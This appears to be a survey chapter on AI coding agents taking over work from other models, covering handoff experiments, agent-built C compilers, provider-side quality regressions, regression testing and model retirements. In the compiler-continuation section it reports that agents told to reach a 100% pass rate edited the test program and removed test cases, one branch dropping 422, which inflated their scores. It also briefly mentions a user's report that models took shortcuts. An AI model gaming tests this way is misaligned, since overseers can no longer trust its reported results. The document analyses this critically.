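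The choice is less one-sided for the GPT pair. Because Luna is cheap, continuing from its full record costs $36 per 100 tasks, against $51 for a restart. But the restart solves about 16 more tasks, which most users would probably find worth the extra $15.

The table also shows how much harm came from the weak model's record and how much from its half-finished edits. Dropping the record but keeping the files raised the solve rate by 3.1 points for Opus (95% interval 1.3 to 5.0) and by 12.2 for Sol (9.2 to 15.4). Dropping the files too added 6.8 points for Opus and 4.0 for Sol. So inherited edits account for about two thirds of what Opus lost and a quarter of what Sol lost. Missing context cannot explain these losses, since the restarted model had the least information and the best results. The gain from dropping the files is less certain than the gain from dropping the record, because Ganz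 and colleagues give no interval for it and ran each configuration only once per task.

Anchoring, a tendency to stay close to whatever is already there, may be one reason the record does harm. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) measured this in small code models. Models that saw their failed program made local edits to it, while models that started afresh wrote programs that differed more from it. Anchoring did less harm as model size increased, so the effect may be weaker in a model like Opus. Ganz and colleagues also tested whether Opus did badly because it took Haiku's mistakes for its own. Telling it that a different model had done the earlier work raised its solve rate from 69.3% to 70.5%, which closed only a small part of the gap.

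The full record was expensive because every request carried Haiku's long history. Opus took about as many steps with it as with Haiku's summary, but each step cost 2.2 times as much.

Switching later closed less of the gap. With the full record, Opus closed 57% of the gap after early switches and 39% after late ones, while Sol closed 44% and 30%. Escalating from Haiku is generally poor value, but hard tasks may be an exception. On those, continuing from a summary or from the files alone was cheaper than using Opus from the start and closed 65 to 74% of the gap, though these figures come from only about 24 tasks per switch point.

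Restarting is also unsafe if the first agent has done something outside the repository that must not be repeated. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has paid an invoice but not yet sent the receipt, where starting over would mean paying twice. A restart also needs a complete task description. When users reveal their requirements over several messages, discarding the conversation loses some of those requirements. Ganz and colleagues tested this kind of task outside their coding benchmark, and Opus closed 86% of the gap when it took over the full conversation from Haiku.

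### When a weaker model takes over

A weak model solves more tasks when it continues from a strong model's record. Haiku solved 54.6% of tasks alone, 60.9% with only Opus's files, and 65.6% with Opus's full record, which cost ten cents more per task than working alone. Luna solved 63.6% alone, 75.4% with Sol's files, and 81.0% with the full record. The strong model's edits therefore help on their own, and the full record adds about five points more.

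When the weak model had only the files and not the strong model's summary, it had to retrace the strong model's steps. Haiku took 1.6 times as many steps after the switch as it did with Opus's summary, and Luna took twice as many as it did with Sol's. KC and Budathoki measured this same extra work of rediscovery.

Whether switching to a cheaper model partway through a task is worthwhile depends on prices. Switching from Opus to Haiku saved 40% of the cost of using Opus alone but lost 10 points. Switching from Sol to Luna lost about 5 points but saved 13%, because Sol had already done most of the expensive work.

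The direction of the switch also matters in ordinary dialogue. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) found that switching from one model to another can lower performance, while the reverse switch has no effect or improves it. Testing one direction therefore gives little information about the other.

### Summaries and full records

The two main experiments had opposite results for full records. The raw trace led to the most solved tasks for all three successors in KC and Budathoki's experiment, but the full record led to the fewest in Ganz and colleagues' escalation runs. The relative strength of the models can explain this difference. Devstral benefited most from Qwen's trace and was also the weakest successor without it, so that handoff was closer to a downshift. KC and Budathoki also presented the trace as another agent's history, although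 the test with Opus suggests that this label makes little difference.

Summaries are a reasonable compromise in both experiments. For Qwen and Gemma, they saved at least about as many tokens as the raw trace. In escalation, a summary by the old model was the cheapest option for both pairs, but Sol's solve rate was 11 points lower with it than with the files alone. It isn't clear which model should write the summary. Haiku and Opus did 2 to 3 points better with the old model's version, while the GPT pair showed no clear difference. A summary by the new model costs more in escalation, presumably because the expensive model has to read the full record to write it.

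The evidence on format is mixed. KC and Budathoki found almost no difference in success between prose and fixed fields. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, found a larger difference when GPT-5.4 took over 739 artificial tasks that required tracking earlier decisions and completed work. It met every requirement in 57.9% of tasks when given the full history, 52.1% with structured notes and 42.8% with a prose summary. With a word-for-word excerpt of the most recent conversation, no longer than the structured notes, it did so in 44.7%. The tasks tested reports and calls to simulated tools, and the models didn't edit code.

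An agent can have the information it needs and still fail to use it. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the correct current state of the task, it met every requirement in 85.3% of tasks, compared with 57.9% when it had to work out that state from the full history. In 2 of the 114 takeovers they checked where structured notes recorded that an agent had already updated a customer's address, the successor updated it again.

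All these experiments involve a single handoff, while a repository may go through hundreds. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, studied chains of eight agents in small text games with hidden rules. Each agent played one round and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next, which was enough space to state all the rules. Liu then compared ways of passing on what the agents had learned. On the ten games where GPT-6.1 Sol lost most in the chain, it made the following progress in the last four rounds, on a scale from 0 to 5:

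| What each new round builds on | Average progress |
| --- | --- |
| One agent that plays all rounds and remembers everything | 4.24 |
| A new agent each round, with the full record | 4.29 |
| A new agent each round, with a note written from the full record | 3.47 |
| A new agent each round, with a note written from the last note and one round | 1.65 |

Replacing the agent did no harm as long as the new one got the full record. Compressing the record into a short note lowered the score by 0.82 points, and writing each note from the previous one lowered it by another 1.82, or 70% of the total loss. Some rules only become clear after several rounds, and by then the early observations are gone, because the agent that made them had no reason to think they mattered. Telling the agents to write better notes barely helped. Over all 56 games the loss was much smaller, 0.64 points, and Liu doesn't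 claim it would be the same size in software projects.

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) gives a general reason for such losses. An agent has to write a summary before anyone knows what the next question will be, and summarizing that summary can only lose more information. In the online shop, the first session's notes might well mention the fifteen-minute check but leave out the rejected idea of asking the warehouse whether an order had arrived. The omission would do no harm until double parcels reappeared and another agent had the same idea.

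Liu recommends storing the full record outside the agent's context and writing each new summary from that record. *You don't need long context* (2026) suggests that agents could instead look up parts of the history when they need them. Either approach would preserve the rejected idea, but a successor that searches by keyword might still miss it.

### Hours compared with months

In both coding experiments, the successor takes over within a single task, usually a bug fix. It has the same written description as its predecessor and can recover most of what it doesn't know by reading the code and running tests, as KC and Budathoki's term "rediscovery" suggests. A successor cannot rediscover the false errors from the online shop's warehouse this way. The modest effect on success for Qwen and Gemma therefore doesn't show that missing context is harmless in a project that has been running for months.

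The case for restarting also holds only for small jobs. Restarting a bug fix costs less than a dollar and fits Naur's preference for a fresh start. But after a year of changes, there is no single task description to restart from, and users depend on behaviour that nobody wrote down. A new model then has to continue from the existing code, whatever its quality, often with standing instructions the team wrote for the old model.

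## A compiler continued by other model families

Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution*, tested a handoff of a whole project instead of a single bug fix. Agents running GLM 5.2 had written a C compiler in a repository of 105,420 lines. The researchers then split the project into two branches. New GLM 5.2 agents continued one, and agents running DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model from a different family, continued the other. The GLM branch provides a rough comparison for the branch that changed model family.

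Both branches started from the same commit, with the project's saved records but without the earlier agents' conversations.

### How Genesis divides the work

The harness, Genesis, relies on short-lived agents. The median agent in the two continuations ran for about a quarter of an hour. Genesis places each agent with two coordinates, written as

w = (v, p)

where v is the current accepted version of the whole project and p is the folder in which the agent's responsibility begins. The agent can read the entire project, but its instructions and the area it may change depend on p.

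Suppose the compiler gets division wrong on one type of processor. A manager agent in the top folder starts a second manager in the folder for machine code, which starts an "executor" in the subfolder for that processor. Each of these steps is a delegation, (v, p) ⇝ (v, q), which changes the folder but not the version. The executor edits its own working copy of the project, so a mistake cannot affect the other agents' copies. It returns the proposed change and its session ends.

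The manager that started the executor looks at the tests, the constraints on that folder and how the change fits with other work. It can accept the change, reject it or ask for more. If it accepts, the project moves to a new version, (v, p) → (v′, p′), and later agents start from v′. The folder p′ is the same as p unless the change moved, renamed or deleted it. If the manager rejects the change, the code does not enter the project's history, but the manager can save a note on why it failed.

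### What the context contracts contain

Genesis keeps notes of this kind in context contracts, which are version-controlled CONTEXT.md files in individual folders. When an agent starts work in a folder, Genesis uses these files to assemble the agent's context, so an agent working on one part of the compiler can get the rules for that part without reading those for the others.

Some contracts describe how parts of a program must fit together. In a graphics program that Huang and colleagues also built with Genesis, the contract for the source code separates four parts, including one that translates drawing instructions and one that displays the result. It specifies how the parts lay out the data they exchange and what they do when an error occurs. Other contracts are more like change logs. The one in the DeepSeek branch's test folder lists the test cases that the agents removed and changes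 to the test program.

Contracts that agents don't keep up to date become the inaccurate documentation that Parnas described. In another project, Genesis translated part of a package for simulating stars from Fortran into Rust. The agents created 26 contracts during the 33-hour run and later made 62 updates to 19 of them. Huang and colleagues counted these edits but did not measure how often agents read the contracts or whether the updates improved anyone's work.

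### Two branches from one compiler

The agents on both branches were told to finish all remaining work and "achieve 100% pass rate". One test suite uses programs from LLVM, a large open-source compiler project. The test program compiles each one, runs it and compares the output with a stored answer. Another suite, c-testsuite, has 220 C programs. The agents also had to compile the widely used compression library LZ4 and database SQLite, and they wrote unit tests for the compiler's own parts.

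| | Starting compiler | GLM 5.2 branch | DeepSeek V4 Flash branch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents started | 562 | 98 | 178 |
| Hours | 136.6 | 22.0 | 17.1 |
| Deepest delegation | 5 levels | 4 levels | 8 levels |
| Commits on the main line | 619 | 88 | 31 |
| Lines at the end | 105,420 | 116,991 | 133,154 |
| LLVM programs passed | 1,558 of 1,870 | 1,445 of 1,448 | 1,820 of 1,820 |
| c-testsuite programs passed | 220 of 220 | 220 of 220 | 220 of 220 |
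| Unit tests | 1,136 | 1,226 | 1,350 |
| Model cost | $763 | $168 (estimate) | $7 |

Agents in both branches extended the inherited compiler instead of starting over, but their work was organised differently. In the DeepSeek branch, half of the recorded agents worked three or more levels below the top manager, compared with 12% in the GLM branch.

The size of the commits differed even more. The GLM branch grew by 11,571 lines, about 131 per commit, and the DeepSeek branch by 27,734 lines, about 895 per commit. Most of this difference seems to come from how the managers bundled the work, since a commit on the main line of the project's history can combine the work of several agents. The GLM branch had 90 recorded agents that changed code, about one per commit, while the DeepSeek branch had 160, about five per commit. Growth per code-changing agent was much closer, at roughly 129 and 173 lines.

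Growth is also a poor measure of rewriting, because an agent that replaces 500 lines with 500 others leaves the total unchanged. Huang and colleagues report that the branches differed in churn (lines added and deleted) as well as in final size.

### A test suite that shrank along the way

The rise in pass rates in the table, from 83% to almost 100%, may overstate the improvement. The agents that had to reach 100% could also edit the test program and the list of cases, and the list got shorter in both branches.

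The starting score was too low. In it, 275 programs were marked as giving the wrong result and 37 as failing to compile. An audit during the continuation found that the test program mishandled a line break at the end of some outputs. Correcting this showed that 190 of the 275 results were right, so the starting compiler had passed 1,748 of the 1,870 programs (93.5%) and failed 122.

The DeepSeek branch removed 50 cases in three batches. A few removals are easy to defend, such as two helper programs that were not tests and two cases for a type of processor that the test machine did not have. Others are more doubtful, including seven cases for integers of arbitrary size, which a compiler may or may not support. All the remaining 1,820 programs passed, so the agents must have fixed at least 72 of the 122 failures, and any loss of behaviour covered by the original list must be among the 50 removed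 cases. This is fairly good evidence, although it relies on a test program that the agents had also altered in other ways, such as how it compares outputs. The contract in the test folder also helps readers reconstruct what the agents removed.

We can conclude much less about the GLM branch. Its final test list has 422 fewer cases than the original. Even if the missing cases include all 122 that the starting compiler failed, at least 300 programs that it handled correctly were no longer tested. The branch's score of 1,445 out of 1,448 therefore doesn't show whether the GLM agents broke none of those programs or dozens.

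SQLite is a small example of the same problem. The starting compiler passed a basic run of the database. The final record lists SQLite as compiled, linked and run for the DeepSeek branch, but only as compiled for the GLM branch. The GLM branch may have regressed, or the agents may not have run the program again.

Among the large external test suites, only c-testsuite kept the same number of programs throughout. All three versions of the compiler passed all 220, so these results show no lost behaviour, but 220 programs test only part of what a C compiler has to do. Huang and colleagues took the results from records saved at the end of each run and did not rerun the suite.

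### What the same system shows on fixed tests

Regressions are easier to see in two of the other Genesis projects, which kept their tests fixed. One was a separate C compiler that DeepSeek V4 Flash agents wrote from scratch. The researchers had results for three successive versions on the same 100 random C programs from a generator called Csmith. A program passed if it gave the same result as when compiled with Clang, an established C compiler. The three versions passed 61, 93 and 93 programs, and the later two still passed all of the original 61. The other seven programs timed out under both compilers. The two continuation branches were not checked this way because Csmith was not installed.

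The graphics program progressed less smoothly. Its tests included 1,184 web pages for the WebGL2 standard. Between two versions, the number of passing pages rose from 1,130 to 1,164. Agents had repaired 39 pages but broken five others, which the researchers could see only because they could compare the same pages before and after. Later agents fixed those five, and the final version passed all 1,184.

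The continued compilers could be compared in the same way, because the starting version and both final versions are identified by commit. Anyone with the repository could run the original 1,870 programs on all three, using one corrected test program. Huang and colleagues don't report doing this. They describe the continuation as evidence that development can go on after a change of model, not as a ranking of the two models.

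### Whether the contracts made the difference

Both branches inherited the context contracts, so the experiment cannot show whether the contracts helped. The successors may have relied on them or learned what they needed from the code and the tests.

Huang and colleagues plan to test this with two versions, A and B, that have identical program code but different accompanying records:

Code(A) = Code(B), but Dev(A) ≠ Dev(B)

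Dev stands for everything in the repository except program code, such as the contracts and the notes on where changes came from. Agents with the same model, task, tools and budget would continue each version, and the researchers would compare completed tasks, regressions on the inherited tests and resources used. This applies the first section's test for missing context to a whole project.

A compiler may also be a poor test for the effect, because most of the reasons for its code are available outside the project, unlike the reason for the online shop's check. C has a public standard, and a successor can check almost any doubtful case against an existing compiler.

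The evidence about changed model behaviour is also limited. Each branch ran only once, so the deeper delegation in the DeepSeek branch could be a habit of the model or chance. The branches also had no common budget, and DeepSeek used 911 million tokens while GLM used 547 million. The starting compiler had at least 122 known failures, and agents of a different model family repaired most of them. In SWE-Maintain, by contrast, agents rarely recovered from inherited failures. The obvious difference is that the compiler's agents could run the tests and see what was failing.

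The study shows that a new model family can take over a large agent-written program and improve it. Because it used one starting repository and one run per branch, it cannot show how often this would succeed, or whether it would succeed with a badly built program or one with few tests. The archives also lack a complete log of human actions, so they do not rule out human intervention.

### Anthropic's C compiler

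Anthropic had run a similar project some months earlier, using only one model. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in Rust over two weeks. The account appeared on 5 February 2026, according to Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* (2026).

The project took nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions and cost just under $20,000. At about 100,000 lines, the compiler is close in size to GLM's starting compiler, but it can do more than the published tests show for GLM's. It builds a working Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor, and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. It still needs GCC, the standard open-source compiler, for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it compiles run slower than those GCC compiles with all optimisation switched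 off. Willison reports that Chris Lattner, known for the LLVM and Clang compilers, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

The harness was much simpler than Genesis. It had no managers, and a short script started a new session in an empty container (an isolated computing environment) whenever the last one finished. The agent prompt included instructions to split the problem into small pieces and work out what to do next. Each session first read the READMEs and progress files, which earlier sessions had been told to update often, to learn where the work stood. It then claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder, so that no other agent would start the same one. When agents got stuck on a bug, they often kept a list of approaches that had failed.

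Carlini worked mostly on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. A session with no memory relies on the tests to find out what remains to be done, so if they are wrong, it will solve the wrong problem. Because an agent's context is limited, the tests printed only a few lines and wrote the details to a log file, with each error and its reason on one line so that an agent could search for it. A fast mode ran a random 1% or 10% of the cases. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could recognise a regression, but the samples differed between agents so that together they covered more of the suite.

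The Linux kernel did not fit this scheme, because it either worked or failed as a whole. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. The solution was to compile most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If that kernel worked, the new compiler had handled the selected files correctly. If it failed, an agent could compile more of them with GCC until it found the file that triggered the failure. This let different agents look for different bugs.

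Near the end of the project, new features began to break existing ones frequently. Carlini responded by adding stricter rules to keep commits from breaking working code and a system that tested each new commit. Carlini does not say how much this helped, but reports that attempts to remove the compiler's remaining limitations were only partly successful and that "new features and bugfixes frequently broke existing functionality."

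A change of model cannot explain the breakages, because Opus 4.6 did all the work. The progress files may have left out things that later sessions needed. The code may also have become harder to change, although one agent had the job of merging duplicate code and another of improving the design. Carlini thinks the compiler had nearly reached the limit of what the model could do. By then the easy features were finished and each new one touched more of the existing code, so breakages could have increased even if the code was no worse. These explanations are hard to tell apart because the account doesn't give the number of breakages.

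## Updates that change how an agent writes code

Carlini used one model for the whole of Anthropic's compiler project, but a coding agent's behaviour can change even when its model doesn't. Its behaviour also depends on its harness and on the serving system, the machines and software on which the provider runs the model. The provider can change either one without changing the model's name or anything in the user's repository. Anthropic has twice published an account of how such changes made Claude's output worse.

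### Six changes to Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains complaints from August and September 2025. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) explains a second wave of complaints from that spring.

| What changed | Where | In effect | Days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | Serving system | 5 August 2025 until a gradual fix between 4 and 18 September | 30 to 44 |
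| A wrong setting corrupted some output | Serving system | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | 8 |
| New code for choosing the next token set off a hidden bug | Serving system | 25 August to 4 September (Haiku 3.5) or 12 September 2025 (Opus 3) | 10 or 18 |
| Claude Code reasoned less by default | Harness | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Claude Code kept deleting earlier reasoning | Harness | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | 15 |
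| New instructions limited the length of replies | Harness | 16 to 20 April 2026 | 4 |

Anthropic says none of the six altered the model. Outsiders cannot check this, and Fortune (2026) quotes users who did not trust the explanation. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, accepted it and concluded that the harness caused the second wave.

Both times, users noticed the problem before the company's tests detected it. Complaints began in early August 2025, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late that month because the first reports looked like normal variation in feedback. In March 2026, it again had difficulty distinguishing the first reports from normal variation.

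### Faults in the serving system

In August 2025, a routing error sent some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a million-token context window, and the answers to those requests got worse. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August misrouted many more, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The system usually sent follow-up requests to the same wrong server, so some users got one bad answer after another while others saw nothing unusual. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message misrouted.

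The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Users saw Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious syntax errors in code.

The third fault's history resembles that of the online shop's deleted check. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that the most probable next token sometimes dropped out of consideration, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they traced the problem to calculations that ran at different levels of numerical precision and so gave different results for which token was most probable. They corrected this and removed the workaround, which now looked redundant. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug that sometimes made a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens return completely wrong results.

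A comment could have saved the shop's check, but a written record would not have helped Anthropic's engineers. Although they knew why they had added the workaround, nobody knew what else it did. The bug was also hard to reproduce because it came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The engineers eventually replaced the approximate method with an exact one.

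Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and spot checks and releases changes to a small "canary" group first. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. An agent that writes a syntax error can see the program fail and correct the line, so a benchmark that counts finished tasks may show no loss. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the live system, where a routing error would show up.

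### Changes to Claude Code

The changes of 2026 were deliberate, although one of them contained a bug. Claude Code has an effort setting for how long the model reasons before it acts. On high, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen, so Anthropic lowered the default to medium. In its tests, medium effort had led to slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, but the company misjudged how much users would mind the loss. Claude Code displayed a notice about the change, but most users kept the default. A loss that is slight on average can be large for people whose tasks are hard. Fortune reports that a senior AI executive at AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", though it is unclear which of the changes prompted that complaint.

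The second change affected the model's record of its own reasoning, which Claude Code normally keeps in the conversation so that the model can later see why it made an edit. To save money, Anthropic wanted to clear the older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug made Claude Code clear it again at every later turn. The agent kept editing with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The immediate cause was missing context, although to users it looked like a change in the model.

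The faulty code got past human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests and the staff's own use of the product. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments inside the company made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause. It later had Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 review the faulty change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also read the other repositories involved, but Opus 4.6 did not.

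The third change was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless a task needed more detail. Anthropic added it because the new Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy. Several weeks of testing showed no loss. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

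A drop of that size is easy to miss. Suppose a test set has 500 tasks and a model passes 70% of them. The difference between two independent runs then has a standard error of

√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.029

or 2.9 percentage points, so chance alone often produces a gap of 3 points. For a 3-point drop to equal two standard errors, the set would need nearly 1,900 tasks.

The length limits came out on the same day as Opus 4.7, so a user who upgraded and got worse code could easily have blamed the model. Researchers running benchmarks can make the same mistake. Orlanski and colleagues measured erosion for Opus 4.7 in Claude Code 2.1.111, which falls between versions 2.1.101 (10 April) and 2.1.116 (20 April). Their runs may therefore have included the limits.

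A team that used its own harness and reached Claude through Anthropic's API would have avoided all three problems of 2026, but not those of 2025, which also affected the API. To explain a change in an agent's work, a team therefore needs a record of the harness version, the settings and the date as well as the model's name.

### How a better average can hide losses

When a provider does replace the model, it usually announces higher average scores. Suppose a team tries an old and a new model on the same 1,000 tasks:

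| | New model passes | New model fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old model passes | 660 | 40 |
| Old model fails | 100 | 200 |

The old model passes 700 tasks and the new one 760. The net gain is 6 percentage points, but 40 things that used to work now fail. The share of outcomes that changed is

Changed outcomes = (losses + gains) ÷ all tasks = (40 + 100) ÷ 1,000 = 14%

The two averages alone would not show this. With scores of 70% and 76%, the share of tasks whose outcome changed could be anywhere from 6%, if the new model passes every task the old one passed, to 54%, if the old model passed all 240 tasks that the new one fails.

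The 40 losses may matter more to the team than the 100 gains. If the old model always handled dates correctly, reviewers may have stopped looking closely at date code. If the new model gets dates wrong, they could miss the mistakes.

Some of the 14% would be due to chance. A task that a model solves 90% of the time gives different results in 18% of paired runs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Running the old model twice shows how many outcomes change without any update, and only changes beyond that number can be attributed to the new version.

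### Whether the losses can be predicted

If a team could tell in advance which tasks an update would break, it could review those more closely or keep the old model for them. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for such warning signs. They call a task that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip, and define the rate as a share of what used to work:

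Negative flip rate = losses ÷ tasks the old model passed

In the example above, this is 40/700, or 5.7%.

Sheng and Lu tested six updates of small open models, such as Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, on multiple-choice questions, mathematics problems and short programming tasks. Each model always generated its most probable next token, which removes most of the chance variation. Excluding the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3, where the new model was far stronger, the updates raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points. But in each of these five updates, the new model failed at least 8% of the tasks that the old model had solved in HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks.

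One of these functions has to count collisions when n cars drive one way and n drive the other way on the same road. Every car meets every oncoming car, so the answer is n × n. Qwen2.5 wrote this correctly, but Qwen3 wrote `n*(n-1)//2`, which counts the pairs within a single group of n cars.

The researchers compared several possible warning signs. One was confidence, the average log-probability a model assigns to the tokens of its own answer. Another was likelihood drift, the difference between the likelihoods the old and new models assign to the same text. They scored each sign by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen negative flip above a randomly chosen task that is not a negative flip. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

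No sign worked in every case. For code, likelihood drift and a related measure most often improved on the new model's confidence, but the benefit varied by update. Across all HumanEval tasks, likelihood drift alone scored 0.76 for the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 and 0.52 for the update from Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2.

Low confidence in the old model was a better predictor of which tasks an update would break on multiple-choice questions than on code. It scored 0.74 to 0.84 on the MMLU-Pro benchmark's multiple-choice questions, but only 0.44 to 0.64 on HumanEval's coding tasks, which is close to guessing. Retesting only the tasks that the old model was unsure about would therefore miss many of the losses in code.

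Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. The only clear gain they report was 1.8 points, about three HumanEval tasks, for the Gemma update. In the other cases, the old model failed tasks that the new one would have solved, which cancelled most of the benefit. They picked the warning sign for each update after seeing the results, so a team choosing in advance would probably do worse.

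These results are weak. They come from small models and few programming tasks (10 to 17 negative flips per update on HumanEval), and none of the models worked as an agent in a repository. The method also needs the model's internal probabilities, which providers of closed models generally don't expose. For teams that use Claude Code or Codex, testing an update on the kinds of work that matter to them is more practical.

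### Tests by type of risk

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a procedure for testing a model update before deploying it. The team first writes a "production contract" that states what it requires of the model. It then collects test prompts for each type of risk and scores each type separately. A compatibility gate blocks the update if any score falls below its minimum.

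In one example, a team uses a model to write server code. A new model passes the gate only if its database code passes more than 95% of the tests, all its JSON (a text format for exchanging data) is valid, and a security check finds no violations. If a new model writes better database code but returns one broken JSON file, its average score may rise, but the gate still stops the update until somebody has reviewed it.

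Chishti and colleagues tried part of this by hand on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. They wrote 25 prompts on authentication, data validation and structured output, and ran each three to five times on Claude's website. Code for authentication and databases stayed mostly stable, but code for tasks involving JSON did not. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an extra object, Sonnet 4.5 stopped early with errors, and Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript instead of Python.

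Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also changed the type of exception, the signal a function sends when something goes wrong. Code written to catch one type will not catch another. Patel and colleagues linked such changes to later failures, so it is useful to test for them.

The trial shows that versions differ in ways that matter to a program, but it doesn't show how often. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. Chishti and colleagues take this as a hint of a silent change at Anthropic, but with so few runs it could as easily be chance. If a model breaks a rule in 10% of its answers, five runs will all pass 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. The researchers chose their limits by intuition, and they list both the choice of limits and the number of runs as open problems.

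### Fixed versions and gradual replacement

A team can postpone some of these problems by pinning the model version. Providers sell many models under dated names such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, and software that requests a dated name does not switch to a newer model when one is released. Pinning does not prevent every problem, since the faults of August 2025 affected users who had requested Sonnet 4 and were still getting it. Pinning the harness version also protects against changes to the harness, but the team then misses its bug fixes.

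The team also needs a regression set, a fixed collection of tasks with known results, preferably from its own repository. By running it several times on the old and new versions, the team can see gains and losses separately. Weekly runs on an unchanged version may reveal a change in the serving system. The set should include long jobs and interrupted sessions, because short tasks in new sessions would never have triggered the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning.

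Replacing a model gradually limits the damage from whatever the tests miss. A team might give the new model a tenth of its changes for two weeks, starting with code that is easy to check and restore. Anthropic now plans gradual releases and waiting periods for any change to Claude Code that might reduce the model's intelligence, and wants more of its staff to use the same version as the public. But the canary groups of 2025 did not catch the faults, so a small first stage helps only if somebody measures the results closely enough.

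### When the old model disappears

All of this works only as long as the provider keeps the old model available. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it removes a generally available model from the API, and three months for specialised variants, such as those for Codex, unless safety or legal reasons require a faster retirement. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 had a shutdown date of 11 December 2026, so a team could use it for about 16 months.

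People who use Codex through a ChatGPT subscription get less notice before a model is removed. On 31 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-5.4 from Codex for these users one month later. Vaughan (2026), in *GPT-5.4 Retires on 31 August*, counts this as the third round of removals from Codex that year.

The next model, GPT-5.5, came to ChatGPT and Codex on its launch day, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. Sada El-Balad's *وداعًا GPT-5.5.. أوبن إيه آي تحدد موعد إيقاف النموذج وتطالب المستخدمين بالانتقال* (2026) gives that date as 23 April 2026. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reports that OpenAI set the model's removal for 14 October, 174 days later. OpenAI pointed Codex users to GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra.

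A team that chose GPT-5.6 Sol would soon have to switch again. TechRadar's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) gives 23 December as its last day in Codex, 70 days after GPT-5.5's. OpenAI said it generally retires models "two generations back" to free computing capacity for newer ones.

OpenAI did not remove GPT-5.5 from the API, where the model still had no shutdown date on 1 December, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). OpenAI also let people keep using GPT-5.4 in Codex if they signed in with an API key. A team that wants time to test can therefore pay for API access and keep using the old model.

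A forced switch to another model can introduce unwanted behaviour. After OpenAI removed some models from Codex in an earlier round, one user of its community forum wrote that the specialised Codex models had followed specifications exactly, while the general models GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 added things and took shortcuts. This is one person's impression, but a regression set could test for the difference, for instance by counting unrequested changes.

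Providers also handle requests for retired models differently. OpenAI's API returns an error. Google planned to reroute requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models from 1 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). Rerouting keeps the software running, but an error is safer for a codebase because somebody has to notice it. With rerouting, a team may believe it is still using the version it pinned while a different model writes its code.

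Testing tools can disappear as well. OpenAI scheduled Evals, its platform for such tests, to close on 30 November 2026. A team should therefore keep its regression set in its own repository, together with the code the old model wrote and the results from several runs. Once the model is retired, nobody can rerun it to check whether a difference was due to chance.

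## Instruction files written for earlier models

A team that switches models usually keeps the standing instructions it wrote for the old one. The harness loads these at the start of every session from a context file, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code or AGENTS.md for Codex and several other agents. Teams most often make up for an agent's lack of memory by adding facts to this file. In the online shop, a line about the warehouse's false errors might have saved the check against double orders. But agents have to read the whole file every session, and they may keep following a line that is no longer true.

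### Whether context files help

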